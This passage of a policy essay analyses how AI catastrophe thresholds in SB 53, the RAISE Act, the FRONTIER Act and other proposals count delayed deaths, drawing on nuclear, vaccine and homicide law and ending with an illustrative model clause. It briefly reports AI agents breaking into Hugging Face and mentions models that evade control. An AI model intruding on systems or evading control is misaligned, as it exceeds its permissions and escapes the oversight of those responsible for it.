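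The narrow reading has a practical problem too, because nobody could identify the 51st victim. About one in five Americans dies of cancer, so about 4,000 of the 20,000 residents would die of it without the attack. With 100 more deaths from the attack, the attributable fraction would be 100 / 4,100, or 2.4 percent, and chance could move the total by 50 or 60 deaths in either direction. Scientists could estimate the toll from the dose, or look for an unusual type of cancer, but they could not count the victims from death certificates.

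The developer first decides whether an incident has occurred. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews developers' reports and may review reports from the public. Each report must give the date of the incident, but the act does not specify whether that means the date of the attack, the first illness or the moment the toll passes 50. The developer can amend its report later. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to report for up to $1 million per violation, so a court might eventually have to settle the question.

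The legislature is unlikely to notice the gap through the act's review process. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

### New York's amended definition

New York's RAISE Act originally had a different threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes that version, which set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Governor Hochul negotiated changes with lawmakers before signing the act on December 19, 2025, and signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*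 (2026).

The amended act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms, which lowers the casualty threshold from 100 to 51. The amendment also loosened the required causal link. Gluck points out that earlier wording would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it. The looser link should make it easier to attribute late deaths to a model, since a long delay gives other people and events more time to intervene. The amendment did not add a period within which the deaths must occur.

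New York developers must report an incident to the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did. In the water example, the developer would not have to be certain of its model's role before reporting. It would still have to decide whether a catastrophic risk can materialize before 51 people are ill, because New York also copied California's definition of an incident.

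New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and victims cannot sue under the act. The state has an advantage in fixing the problem because its regulators can make rules to implement the act, and may be able to specify when to count harm without waiting for the legislature.

### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would put the same numbers into federal law. The bill's text, in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), again requires a single incident and a model that would "materially contribute" to the harm. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), gives the casualty figure as "50+", but the bill requires more than 50. The bill also adds cyber weapons to the weapons list and covers help that is not otherwise publicly available.

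According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the bill counts harm from a catastrophic risk as a critical safety incident, so federal officials could face the same question about when a slow disaster qualifies. The bill would override state laws that impose new duties on developers over risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, so states would find it harder to fill a gap in its definition. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

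The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. The word "imminent" is the closest thing to a time limit in any of these texts, and it is ambiguous about slow harm. If an attacker is about to contaminate the water and the cancers will appear in the 2030s, the exposure is imminent but the deaths are not. If the Secretary had to wait until deaths were near, the exposure would be long past, so "imminent" should refer to the exposure. The Secretary would have a strong reason to read it that way, but a company contesting the order might argue that the deaths must be imminent.

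The AI company Anthropic circulated a narrower draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model's release if it imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. If the draft's wording matches that summary, it covers delayed harm even less well than the FRONTIER Act does, because "imminently" seems to apply to the deaths and injuries themselves.

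According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would require independent evaluators to report a dangerous model to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the release. There would be no victims yet, so the judge would have to rely entirely on a forecast of harm.

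Senate negotiators have discussed a different approach, a "duty of care" that would require AI companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Companies would have to demonstrate reasonable precautions, according to a later report (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). A court could judge a company's precautions by what it knew when it took them, without waiting for delayed deaths. But the negotiators would still have to define which risks are catastrophic.

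| Text | Status in late 2026 | Period for harm to appear | Causal link | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | None | The model materially contributes | The developer first, then state officials and possibly a court |
| RAISE Act, as amended | In effect from January 1, 2027 | None | The same | The same, with a different state agency |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | None in the definition; emergency orders require an imminent risk | The same | The developer for reports, the Commerce Secretary for emergency orders |
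| Anthropic's draft | Circulated in Congress | None known; blocking a release requires an imminent risk | The risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades control | A federal judge |

### Liability in Illinois and the European Union

None of the thresholds in the table determines whether an injured person receives compensation, but a threshold in SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill, would. The bill would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage, if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

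This rule could have perverse results when harm is delayed. If 90 people fell seriously ill in the first year, the harm would be below the threshold and they could sue under ordinary law. If ten more fell ill in the second year, the developer could claim protection against all 100. Without a fixed date for the count, nobody could know in the first year whether the early claims would survive. In October 2026, a House Democrat proposed a draft that would instead make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

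The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has no catastrophe threshold and deals with one claimant at a time. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive provides several presumptions:

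- A court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as required, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- A court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

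The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. The presumption of causation resembles the one in the Vaccine Injury Table, except that a judge decides which injuries are typical of the defect instead of looking them up. The directive has no onset window. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if a personal injury appeared too slowly for the claimant to sue within ten.

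These presumptions would help someone injured by a faulty medical program more than the residents in the water example. Those residents would have to show that helping a poisoner made the model defective, and their cancers would look like any others.

### The extraordinary nuclear occurrence

Nuclear law has a rule for deciding whether an entire event was a disaster. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up insurance and government indemnity for nuclear accidents. In 1966, Congress added a category called the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds that an accident qualifies, victims no longer have to prove negligence, defendants cannot argue that a victim contributed to the injury, and victims have longer to sue.

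The Commission must find both a substantial release of radiation and substantial damage outside the plant. The criteria have changed little since 1968, and eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences* lists them as of August 2026. Doses are in rem, a unit that reflects the biological effect of radiation.

| Finding | What satisfies it | What the Commission can count |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial release (10 CFR 140.84) | A dose above 20 rem to the whole body or bone marrow, 30 to the thyroid or most other organs, or 60 to the skin; or contamination of property above set levels | Doses that people received, could have received or might receive |
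| Substantial damage, by casualties (10 CFR 140.85) | Within 30 days of the event, at least five people die or enter hospital with objective clinical evidence of injury | Only deaths and hospital admissions that have happened |
| Substantial damage, by money (10 CFR 140.85) | At least $2.5 million for one person or $5 million in total; or at least $5,000 for each of 50 people and $1 million in total | Losses that have happened or probably will |

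Either kind of damage is enough. The regulation makes clear when the Commission may rely on predicted harm and when it must count harm that has already occurred, which SB 53 leaves uncertain. The Department of Energy has a parallel rule, reproduced on FindLaw, with the same 30-day count.

The 30 days do not reflect a finding about latency. According to the regulation, its limits for a substantial release serve an administrative purpose and do not mark the dose at which radiation becomes harmful. The regulation gives no reason for choosing 30 days for casualties, but a short period suits the rule's purpose of letting courts know quickly whether victims need to prove negligence.

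The regulation also sets deadlines for the decision. If the Commission does not expect to have enough information within seven days of learning of an accident, it must publish a notice asking for more. If it makes no finding within 90 days of the notice and does not extend the time, the accident does not qualify, which disadvantages the victims.

### Three Mile Island

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied these criteria to the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, which began on March 28, 1979. It published its notice in July and ruled on April 16, 1980, almost 13 months after the accident. Its *Determination* (1980) acknowledges that the accident was extraordinary in the everyday sense, but finds that it did not meet the legal definition.

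The Commission first had to decide when the accident ended. Its staff chose May 9, when releases had fallen to normal operating levels, and treated any later release as a separate incident. Lawyers for local residents argued that the Commission should not rule against their clients while further releases were possible. The Commission disagreed because Congress had wanted quick decisions and the cleanup could take years.

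On those dates, the accident lasted 43 days, longer than the 30-day period for counting casualties. The regulation does not specify whether that period starts when an event begins or when it ends. It would have closed on April 27 if counted from the beginning, while the plant was still releasing radioactive iodine, and on June 8 if counted from the end. The difference did not affect the result, since nobody reported any deaths or injuries from the accident.

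The claim failed because the doses were too low. The staff calculated the dose to an imaginary person who constantly moved to wherever radiation was highest, and even this person's doses were generally about a tenth of the limits. The most exposed real person probably received about 75 millirem, less than 1/250 of the whole-body limit. The residents' lawyers argued that a child who stayed downwind at the plant's boundary for all 43 days would have reached the thyroid limit, but the Commission rejected this scenario as unrealistic. It also said it would not apply the limits rigidly. Reasonable calculations that gave doses in the tens of rem would have been enough.

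The Commission made no finding on damage. The residents claimed for mental suffering, lost business and lower property values, which were hard to estimate before a trial. It was also unclear whether Congress had meant to include losses that radiation did not directly cause. By 2000, victims had received more than $70 million, mostly for evacuation costs. The threshold for total damage was $5 million, and the regulation counts losses from appropriate protective measures, so the accident might well have passed the damage test, but it still could not qualify without a substantial release.

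The Three Mile Island accident exposed a weakness in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's criteria. The Commission's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000) says that when Congress created the category, people assumed a nuclear disaster would release a large amount of radiation in a short time. The accident suggested that a disaster could also develop slowly. The Commission proposed three alternative sets of criteria in 1985 but withdrew them all in 2000, concluding that the old criteria were difficult to apply but matched what Congress had intended.

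The Commission also thought the casualty count would rarely matter, because financial losses would reach their limit first. The same may be true of AI disasters, since companies and insurers can often estimate property damage sooner than doctors can identify late illnesses. But $1 billion is much higher than $5 million, and an attack that harms people without damaging much property might never reach that amount.

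The 2000 decision also answered a 1979 petition that Public Citizen, a consumer group, had helped file. Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) criticizes both the refusal and the delay.

### Later cancers

A cancer from a nuclear accident cannot count toward the 30-day casualty limit. RECA's shortest waiting period for a fallout cancer is two years, and even the World Trade Center Health Program requires 146 days for leukemia. Later cancers do not count toward the financial limits either, because the regulation measures damage by the cost of restoring property, the loss of its use or value, and the cost of protective measures, not by medical bills or lost earnings.

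Suppose an accident exposes 20,000 people to an average of ten rem, and a few of them to more than 20. Nobody becomes ill in the first month, but about 100 people eventually die of cancers caused by the exposure. The release counts as substantial but the casualty count is zero, so the accident qualifies only if evacuation and cleanup cost enough. After contamination on that scale, they almost certainly would.

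If the accident does qualify, a resident who develops leukemia 12 years later does not have to prove negligence. She can sue within three years of when she knew, or reasonably could have known, of her illness and its cause, even if the state's ordinary deadline has passed. But she must prove that radiation from the accident caused the leukemia, which RECA does not require of downwinders. The 30-day limit helps to classify the accident and does not bar later claims.

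One option the Commission withdrew would have accounted for later cancers from the start. Under that option, the Commission would have found substantial damage if the doses to everyone within 50 miles added up to 100,000 person-rem, for example if 10,000 people received ten rem each. A common rule of thumb is one fatal cancer for every 2,000 person-rem, so the limit corresponds to about 50 eventual deaths, almost the same number as in the AI laws.

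That estimate is uncertain, especially when many people each receive a small dose. But officials could have made it within weeks, without waiting for anyone to fall ill or identifying the victims among thousands of other cancer patients. The Commission objected that the same option would have lowered the limit for a substantial release from 20 rem to five, which is unlikely to cause detectable injuries. It gave no separate reason for rejecting the combined dose as a measure of damage.

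## Writing a time window for an AI catastrophe threshold

No AI law or published proposal appears to set an onset window for counting the victims of a catastrophe. A legislature that wanted one would have to decide when the window starts, which harms count and for how long, what the count will be used to decide, how to treat later deaths, and when to review the rule.

An AI disaster raises two causal questions, and an onset window would answer only one. A statute could use the window to presume that a poisoning killed someone who died within a certain time, but not that an AI model helped the poisoner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that harms can be hard to trace to a developer's design choices, and that responsibility is spread among developers, app builders, deployers and users.

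The second question needs its own rule. Reddy argues that AI liability insurance probably depends on statutory presumptions, because several people may act on a model's output before a biological attack, so the output leads to harm less directly than a reactor failure does. According to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake & Andersson, the AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would let a court infer that a design defect caused a harm. Someone with access to the developer's records would still have to examine the model's role. The FRONTIER Act's text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, provides for licensed "independent verification organizations", which might be able to do that examination.

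### What existing proposals contain

The proposal closest to a window is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, a model bill that the advocacy group wrote for state legislatures. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning that victims would not have to prove fault. Harm qualifies if at least 100 people die, or at least 500 suffer serious injury or illness, from a single event or from one developer's models over any twelve months.

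The twelve-month period in effect sets a minimum rate of harm. It is not an onset window, because it does not start at an exposure. A developer whose models caused nine deaths a month would reach 108 in a year and qualify. One whose models caused eight a month would never qualify, even after 960 deaths in ten years, because no twelve-month period would include more than 96.

The ARCH Act sets no time limit for counting deaths from a single event, so deaths 20 years later could count toward the threshold. The lack of a limit could hurt the first victims, because they must sue within six years of when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. Suppose an event kills 60 people in its first year and 40 more over the following ten. Read literally, the bill gives the first families a claim only after the hundredth death, and by then their six years may have run out.

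Proposals for compensating AI victims tend to borrow the vaccine program's fund without its table, and none of the three described here appears to list injuries or specify how soon they must begin. *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposes a public no-fault fund for people injured during regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials that exempt companies from some legal requirements. *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* (Sie) proposes a similar program for patients injured by medical AI. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) suggests the vaccine program's tax on each dose and its rebuttable presumptions of causation as one possible model.

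Other writers focus on who would pay. Trout (2024) proposes a mandatory government indemnity program that charges developers fees based on experts' estimates of risk. An article in Lawfare argues that frontier companies should share the cost of a catastrophe when the responsible company can't cover it. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a defined disaster occurs. The timing problem would be hard to avoid with such a bond, because it matures on a fixed date and investors need to know whether the disaster has met the definition.

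### When the clock starts

An onset window has to start at exposure, because latency is measured from exposure. Other starting dates may be easier to establish, but a window that runs from them doesn't track latency. For example, the ARCH Act makes a developer who publishes a model's weights liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm that occurs within five years of the release. Five years may be a sensible limit on responsibility for a model that nobody can withdraw, but it isn't based on how long the harm takes to appear. If a developer publishes weights in January 2028 and an attacker uses them to spread a slow-acting poison in December 2032, most of the deaths will come after the limit expires in January 2033.

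The date on which the developer reports the incident would be a worse choice, as an invented case shows. An incident exposes a group of people on a single day and will eventually kill 80 of them. Half of the deaths come by day 60, and the rest taper off exponentially, so half of the remaining victims die in each further 60 days. The number dead by day t is

D(t) = 80 × (1 − 2^(−t/60)).

A 90-day window that starts on the day of exposure includes about 52 deaths. If the window instead started when the developer reported the incident, and the developer reported on day 45, it would run from day 45 to day 135 and include about 31. Waiting six weeks to report would have brought the incident below California's threshold of more than 50.

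If an exposure lasts longer than a day, as when contaminated water flows for a month, the earliest-onset limit should run from a person's first drink and the latest-onset limit from their last, so that the rule does not exclude someone because their exposure started late or continued for a long time. A contagious disease is harder to handle because people keep becoming infected after the original release. Each person's window should run from their own infection. The total can't be final until the outbreak ends, so the law must also specify who decides when it has ended. Otherwise its dates would be as unclear as those in the nuclear 30-day rule.

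Even with the right starting date, a developer may gain by hiding an incident. AI companies disclosed some 2026 incidents months after they happened, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. In October, the White House's AI task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" but did not specify the consequences (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

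If someone conceals a poisoning, the law should pause the deadlines for official findings, penalties and lawsuits, which could otherwise pass before the truth comes out. It should not pause the onset window, because concealment does not change how long the poison takes to kill. A victim who fell ill 40 days after exposure would fit the same window even if the truth came out two years later, so pausing it would mostly add unrelated cases. If concealment meant that people went on drinking the poisoned water, a latest-onset limit that runs from the last exposure already allows for this.

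Concealment also destroys evidence. Hospitals may have discarded blood samples, and doctors may have recorded poisonings as heart failure. If the rule counted only laboratory-confirmed deaths, the developer would benefit from the delay, so the rule also needs a way to count unconfirmed deaths.

### Which harms count

Counting every death among the people exposed is the simplest rule, but it fails because it includes deaths the incident didn't cause. In a second invented case, an incident exposes 100,000 people from a population where 900 of every 100,000 die each year. About 222 of them would die within 90 days (900 × 90 / 365) even if the incident harmed nobody. The count would pass 50 on about day 21, and a 30-day window would still include about 74 deaths.

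An agency could instead count the deaths in excess of the expected number. This method cannot identify individual victims, but a catastrophe threshold requires only a total. The difficulty is that the number of deaths in a population varies by chance from one period to another, by roughly the square root of the expected number, and heat waves and influenza add to this variation.

| People exposed | Length of count | Expected deaths | Typical variation by chance | 51 extra deaths as a multiple of that variation |
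|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90 days | 222 | 15 | 3.4 |
| 100,000 | One year | 900 | 30 | 1.7 |
| 1 million | 90 days | 2,219 | 47 | 1.1 |
| 10 million | 90 days | 22,192 | 149 | 0.3 |

Fifty-one extra deaths would stand out in the first row, but in the others they would be hard or impossible to distinguish from chance. Counting excess deaths therefore works for an incident confined to one city if the agency acts within a few months, but not for a small risk spread across a whole country.

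A list of recognizable harms works better. Suppose the law counts only deaths from a particular kind of poisoning that normally kills two people per 100,000 each year. Among the 100,000 people in the second case, about 0.5 deaths from that cause would be expected in 90 days. If the agency found 51, the incident would almost certainly have caused at least 50 of them. Acute radiation sickness is even rarer outside accidents. A laboratory can also sometimes match a toxin or a strain of bacteria to the one released, as it can match the chickenpox vaccine virus.

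Many harms that people attribute to AI have no distinctive sign that identifies their cause. If a cyberattack closes a city's emergency rooms, some patients will die of heart attacks that doctors could have treated, and their death certificates will look like those of other people who died of heart attacks. Families have sued AI companies over suicides and psychosis after long conversations with chatbots. Hilbert reports that ChatGPT alone receives more than 2 million messages a week that indicate psychosis or mania, but such a message does not show that the chatbot caused the illness.

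No onset window can separate suicides caused by a chatbot from those that would have happened anyway. About 14 of every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so a chatbot with 50 million American users would have about 7,000 suicides among them each year even if it caused none. If it caused another 100, enough to meet the ARCH Act's threshold, the total would rise by 1.4 percent, only slightly more than it typically varies by chance.

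The best reply is to keep such harms off the list and use other rules for them. A family can bring an individual claim, and the chat records may show what the model told the person, which is much better evidence of the cause than most people with cancer have. A law can also require action before anyone counts victims. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that three of the Act's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. Deaths from the closed emergency rooms could still count as excess deaths if the affected population were small enough.

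### How long to count

In the case with 80 deaths, the length of the window decides whether the incident is legally a catastrophe.

| Window | Deaths counted | More than 50? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 23 | No |
| 60 days | 40 | No |
| 90 days | 52 | Yes, narrowly |
| 180 days | 70 | Yes |
| One year | 79 | Yes |

The expected number of deaths reaches 50 near day 85 and 51 near day 88, so a 90-day window would, on average, leave only two days to spare. If each of the 80 victims independently has a 65 percent chance of dying by day 90, the chance that at least 51 do so is about 61 percent. In the other 39 percent of cases, the incident would fall short despite having the same final toll, because a few people lived slightly longer.

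One improvement is to count people when they become seriously ill instead of when they die. California's threshold includes serious injuries, and the Vaccine Injury Table uses the date of the first symptom. If victims who survive the first three weeks are seriously ill for three weeks before dying, the 51st person becomes seriously ill on about day 67 instead of dying on day 88. The law would have to define a serious injury, which SB 53 does not.

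A drafter should set the latest-onset limit from the latency of the harm, not from when the count is likely to pass 50. In this case, 95 percent of the deaths occur by about day 259. When a listed harm is rare in unexposed people, a long window adds few background cases, so its main drawback is the delay before a decision. Regular interim counts can reduce that delay.

Interpreting an early death count requires some knowledge of latency. Twenty-three deaths by day 30 mean an eventual total of about 80 if half of the victims die by day 60. The total would be only about 36 with a faster poison that kills half by day 20, and almost 150 with a slower one that takes 120 days to kill half.

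The lack of past cases looks like a serious obstacle to setting a time window for AI catastrophes. The authorities who set vaccine windows could study thousands of injured people and millions of healthy ones. The incidents that the Institute for Law & AI lists for 2026 are intrusions and leaks, such as the break-in by 700 OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None caused mass deaths, so we can't use them to estimate how long such deaths would take.

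Latency depends on what injures people, not on whether an AI model helped to cause the injury. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people, and new cases appeared for about six weeks. Radiation specialists commonly express a lethal dose as the amount that kills, within 60 days, half of the people exposed to it. Both precedents suggest that a 30-day window is too short for some acute injuries.

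These examples also support separate windows for different harms. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sorts risks by their complexity and by how long a response takes, and argues that AI harms do not fit a single category because some are sudden and others build up slowly. Tran applies this to insurance and compensation, and deliberately proposes no specific institution. The same observation is a reason not to use one window for every AI disaster, since a window long enough for a slow poison would include many unrelated injuries if applied to an explosion.

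Latency periods borrowed from known agents would not help with a new one, such as an engineered virus that behaves unlike its relatives. For such an agent, the law could let a health agency set the time window once the first cases appear and revise it as more are reported. This would make the rule less predictable, but a number fixed beforehand would not be based on evidence.

### What the count decides

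An error in a compensation window affects claimants one at a time, whereas an error in a threshold's window can change the legal position of everyone involved in an event. If the 42-day limit for Guillain-Barré syndrome is slightly too short, a few people must prove causation or go without payment. In the case with 80 deaths, a 30-day window would count only 23 of them, so the whole incident would fall below the threshold.

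A drafter needs to know what reaching the threshold triggers before choosing a window that favors victims. Compensation laws often resolve doubt by extending the window, so that more injured people qualify. A longer window would also help victims under the ARCH Act, where 100 deaths trigger strict liability. But under Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), 100 deaths or serious injuries could protect the developer from liability. A longer window could therefore take away victims' claims under that bill.

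A law can reduce the harm from counting errors by giving early counts limited effects. A provisional finding on day 60 might require a developer to preserve records and allow the state to offer medical screening. If the finding is wrong, the developer loses some time and money, but nobody has paid damages or lost the right to sue. The law could delay penalties and changes to liability until a final count. Even then, it could limit the effect to making lawsuits easier to win, as the nuclear rule does.

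The count should also include deaths that the incident may have caused, even if nobody can confirm that it did. The most familiar method would count a death if the incident more likely than not caused it, but this can produce badly wrong totals. Suppose 200 people die, each with a 30 percent chance that the incident was the cause. The best estimate is 60 deaths, but none of the 200 would count. If instead 60 people die, each with a 60 percent chance, the best estimate is 36, but all 60 would count.

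Adding the probabilities avoids both errors. A death with a 30 percent chance of having been caused by AI would count as 0.3 of a death, which would be odd in a lawsuit but suits a threshold that depends only on the total. But the probabilities may be guesses, and thousands of low ones could add up to the threshold even if no catastrophe had happened. Limiting the calculation to people with a listed harm would reduce this risk.

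### Later deaths and the year-and-a-day rule

For about 700 years under English law, an attacker could not be guilty of homicide if the victim died more than a year and a day after the attack, however clear the medical evidence. Ward (1995), in *Move to end year-and-a-day rule for murder*, dates the rule to the Statutes of Gloucester of 1278. UK Parliament's *Law Reform (Year and a Day Rule) Act 1996* (1996), which abolished the rule, describes it as a conclusive presumption that the attacker's act did not cause the death.

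The limit made some sense when doctors had little hope of tracing a death to an old wound. Medical advances gradually undermined it by making the cause of a late death easier to establish and by keeping badly injured people alive for longer. The Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong's *The Year and a Day Rule in Homicide* (1997) gives the example of an attacker who would escape a murder charge because life support kept the victim alive for 13 months. Hong Kong abolished the rule in 2000.

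Tennessee abolished the year-and-a-day rule in the case of Wilbert Rogers, whose victim died about 15 months after a stabbing. The Tennessee Supreme Court found that medical science, better trial procedure and sentencing reforms had weakened the reasons for the rule. Rogers objected that the court had applied the change to him retroactively, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in 2001. The Court called the rule "without question obsolete" in its opinion, which is available from FindLaw.

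A fixed window for counting deaths from an AI incident could become outdated in the same way. Suppose a new treatment lets the 80 victims live longer without saving any of them, so half die by day 120 instead of day 60. A 90-day window would then capture 32 deaths instead of 52, and the incident would no longer qualify, even though the final death toll was the same. Counting people by when they fall ill avoids much of this problem, because treatment usually delays death more than it delays the first symptom. Better tests and new evidence on latency could still make the window wrong.

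A time limit can avoid the flaw of the year-and-a-day rule, which presumed that late deaths had a different cause and allowed no proof to the contrary. When an onset window closes, the law can return to ordinary proof, as the vaccine program does for off-list claims. An AI law should do the same by letting the agency add a later death if evidence connects it to the incident. Otherwise, the law would exclude later deaths regardless of the evidence, as the year-and-a-day rule did.

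When the British Parliament replaced the year-and-a-day rule, it required the Attorney General's consent to prosecute if the death came more than three years after the injury, or if the accused already had a conviction connected with the same events, rather than setting a longer limit. A late death therefore gets extra scrutiny but can still lead to a prosecution. An AI law could similarly require a panel of doctors to approve counting any death that comes years after the incident.

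Finally, the law should require a review of the AI windows at least every two years, as the Agent Orange Act did for its list, and after any incident that tests them. It should also oblige someone to act on each review. Unlike the Agent Orange duty, this one should have no end date, because one bad event may provide more evidence about latency than all the years before it.

### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any law or bill. It assumes a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, like California's, and that a state health department counts them.

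> (1) Each person's counting period starts with the first exposure to the incident and ends a set number of days after the last exposure. (2) The Department counts a death or serious injury if a listed harm began within the counting period. The number of days is 7 for physical trauma and 180 for poisoning or acute radiation sickness. For an infection, the Department sets the number from evidence about the pathogen. (3) The Department publishes a count every 30 days for 180 days and again after one year. It counts a confirmed case as one and an unconfirmed case as the probability that the incident caused it. (4) If the Department expects the count to exceed 50, it makes a provisional finding. The developer must then preserve its records, and the state may offer medical screening. (5) After one year, the Department makes a final finding, which any affected person may challenge in court. Only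 a final finding may lead to penalties. (6) The Department adds an unlisted or later harm, including excess deaths, if the evidence shows that the incident caused it. It may reopen a final finding to do so. This clause does not limit anyone's right to sue. (7) Deadlines for findings, penalties and lawsuits do not run while the developer knowingly withholds information about the incident. (8) Independent scientists review the list of harms and the counting periods every two years and after each final finding. The Department must adopt their recommendations or publish its reasons for refusing within 90 days.

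Suppose the 80 deaths in the first case come from a poison. If the Department counts only people who have died, it finds about 23 victims on day 30. But if toxicologists know how fast the poison works, they can already forecast about 80 deaths, and the Department can make a provisional finding.

If nobody knows the poison's latency, the Department can probably wait until day 60. By then 40 people have died, 17 of them in the second month. The Department needs to know only whether at least 11 more people will die, which is very likely given the second month's deaths. It doesn't need to forecast the final toll, which would be unreliable from two monthly counts. Assuming exponential tapering, counts of 23 and 17 imply a total of about 88, while counts of 21 and 19 would imply 220.

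About 70 people have died by day 180, and all of them must have fallen ill within the window. The final finding is therefore well above the threshold and does not depend on whether a few people died just before or after day 90. Anyone who falls ill after day 180 can still be added under paragraph 6.

Concealment makes the result less certain. If the developer hides the incident until day 200, about 72 people have died. Suppose laboratories can confirm only 20 of the poisonings, and the other 52 have an average probability of 70 percent. The count is then 20 + 36.4, or about 56, which is still above 50. If the average were 55 percent, the count would be under 49, and the developer would benefit from the lost evidence unless investigators found more.

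In the second case, about 222 of the 100,000 people exposed die within 90 days, but none of them has a listed harm that began after the exposure, so the Department's count is zero. If a few deaths resemble a listed poisoning, the Department adds a small probability for each, and the total stays far below 50.

A harder version of the second case tests the clause's weakest part. Suppose the incident was a cyberattack that closed hospitals, and 60 more people died of heart attacks and strokes than otherwise would have. The total would be 282 instead of 222, an increase four times the typical chance variation. The Department could add the 60 excess deaths under paragraph 6 if it ruled out other explanations, such as a heat wave. If the 60 deaths were spread among a million people, the increase would be only about 1.3 times the typical variation, and the Department would probably miss them.
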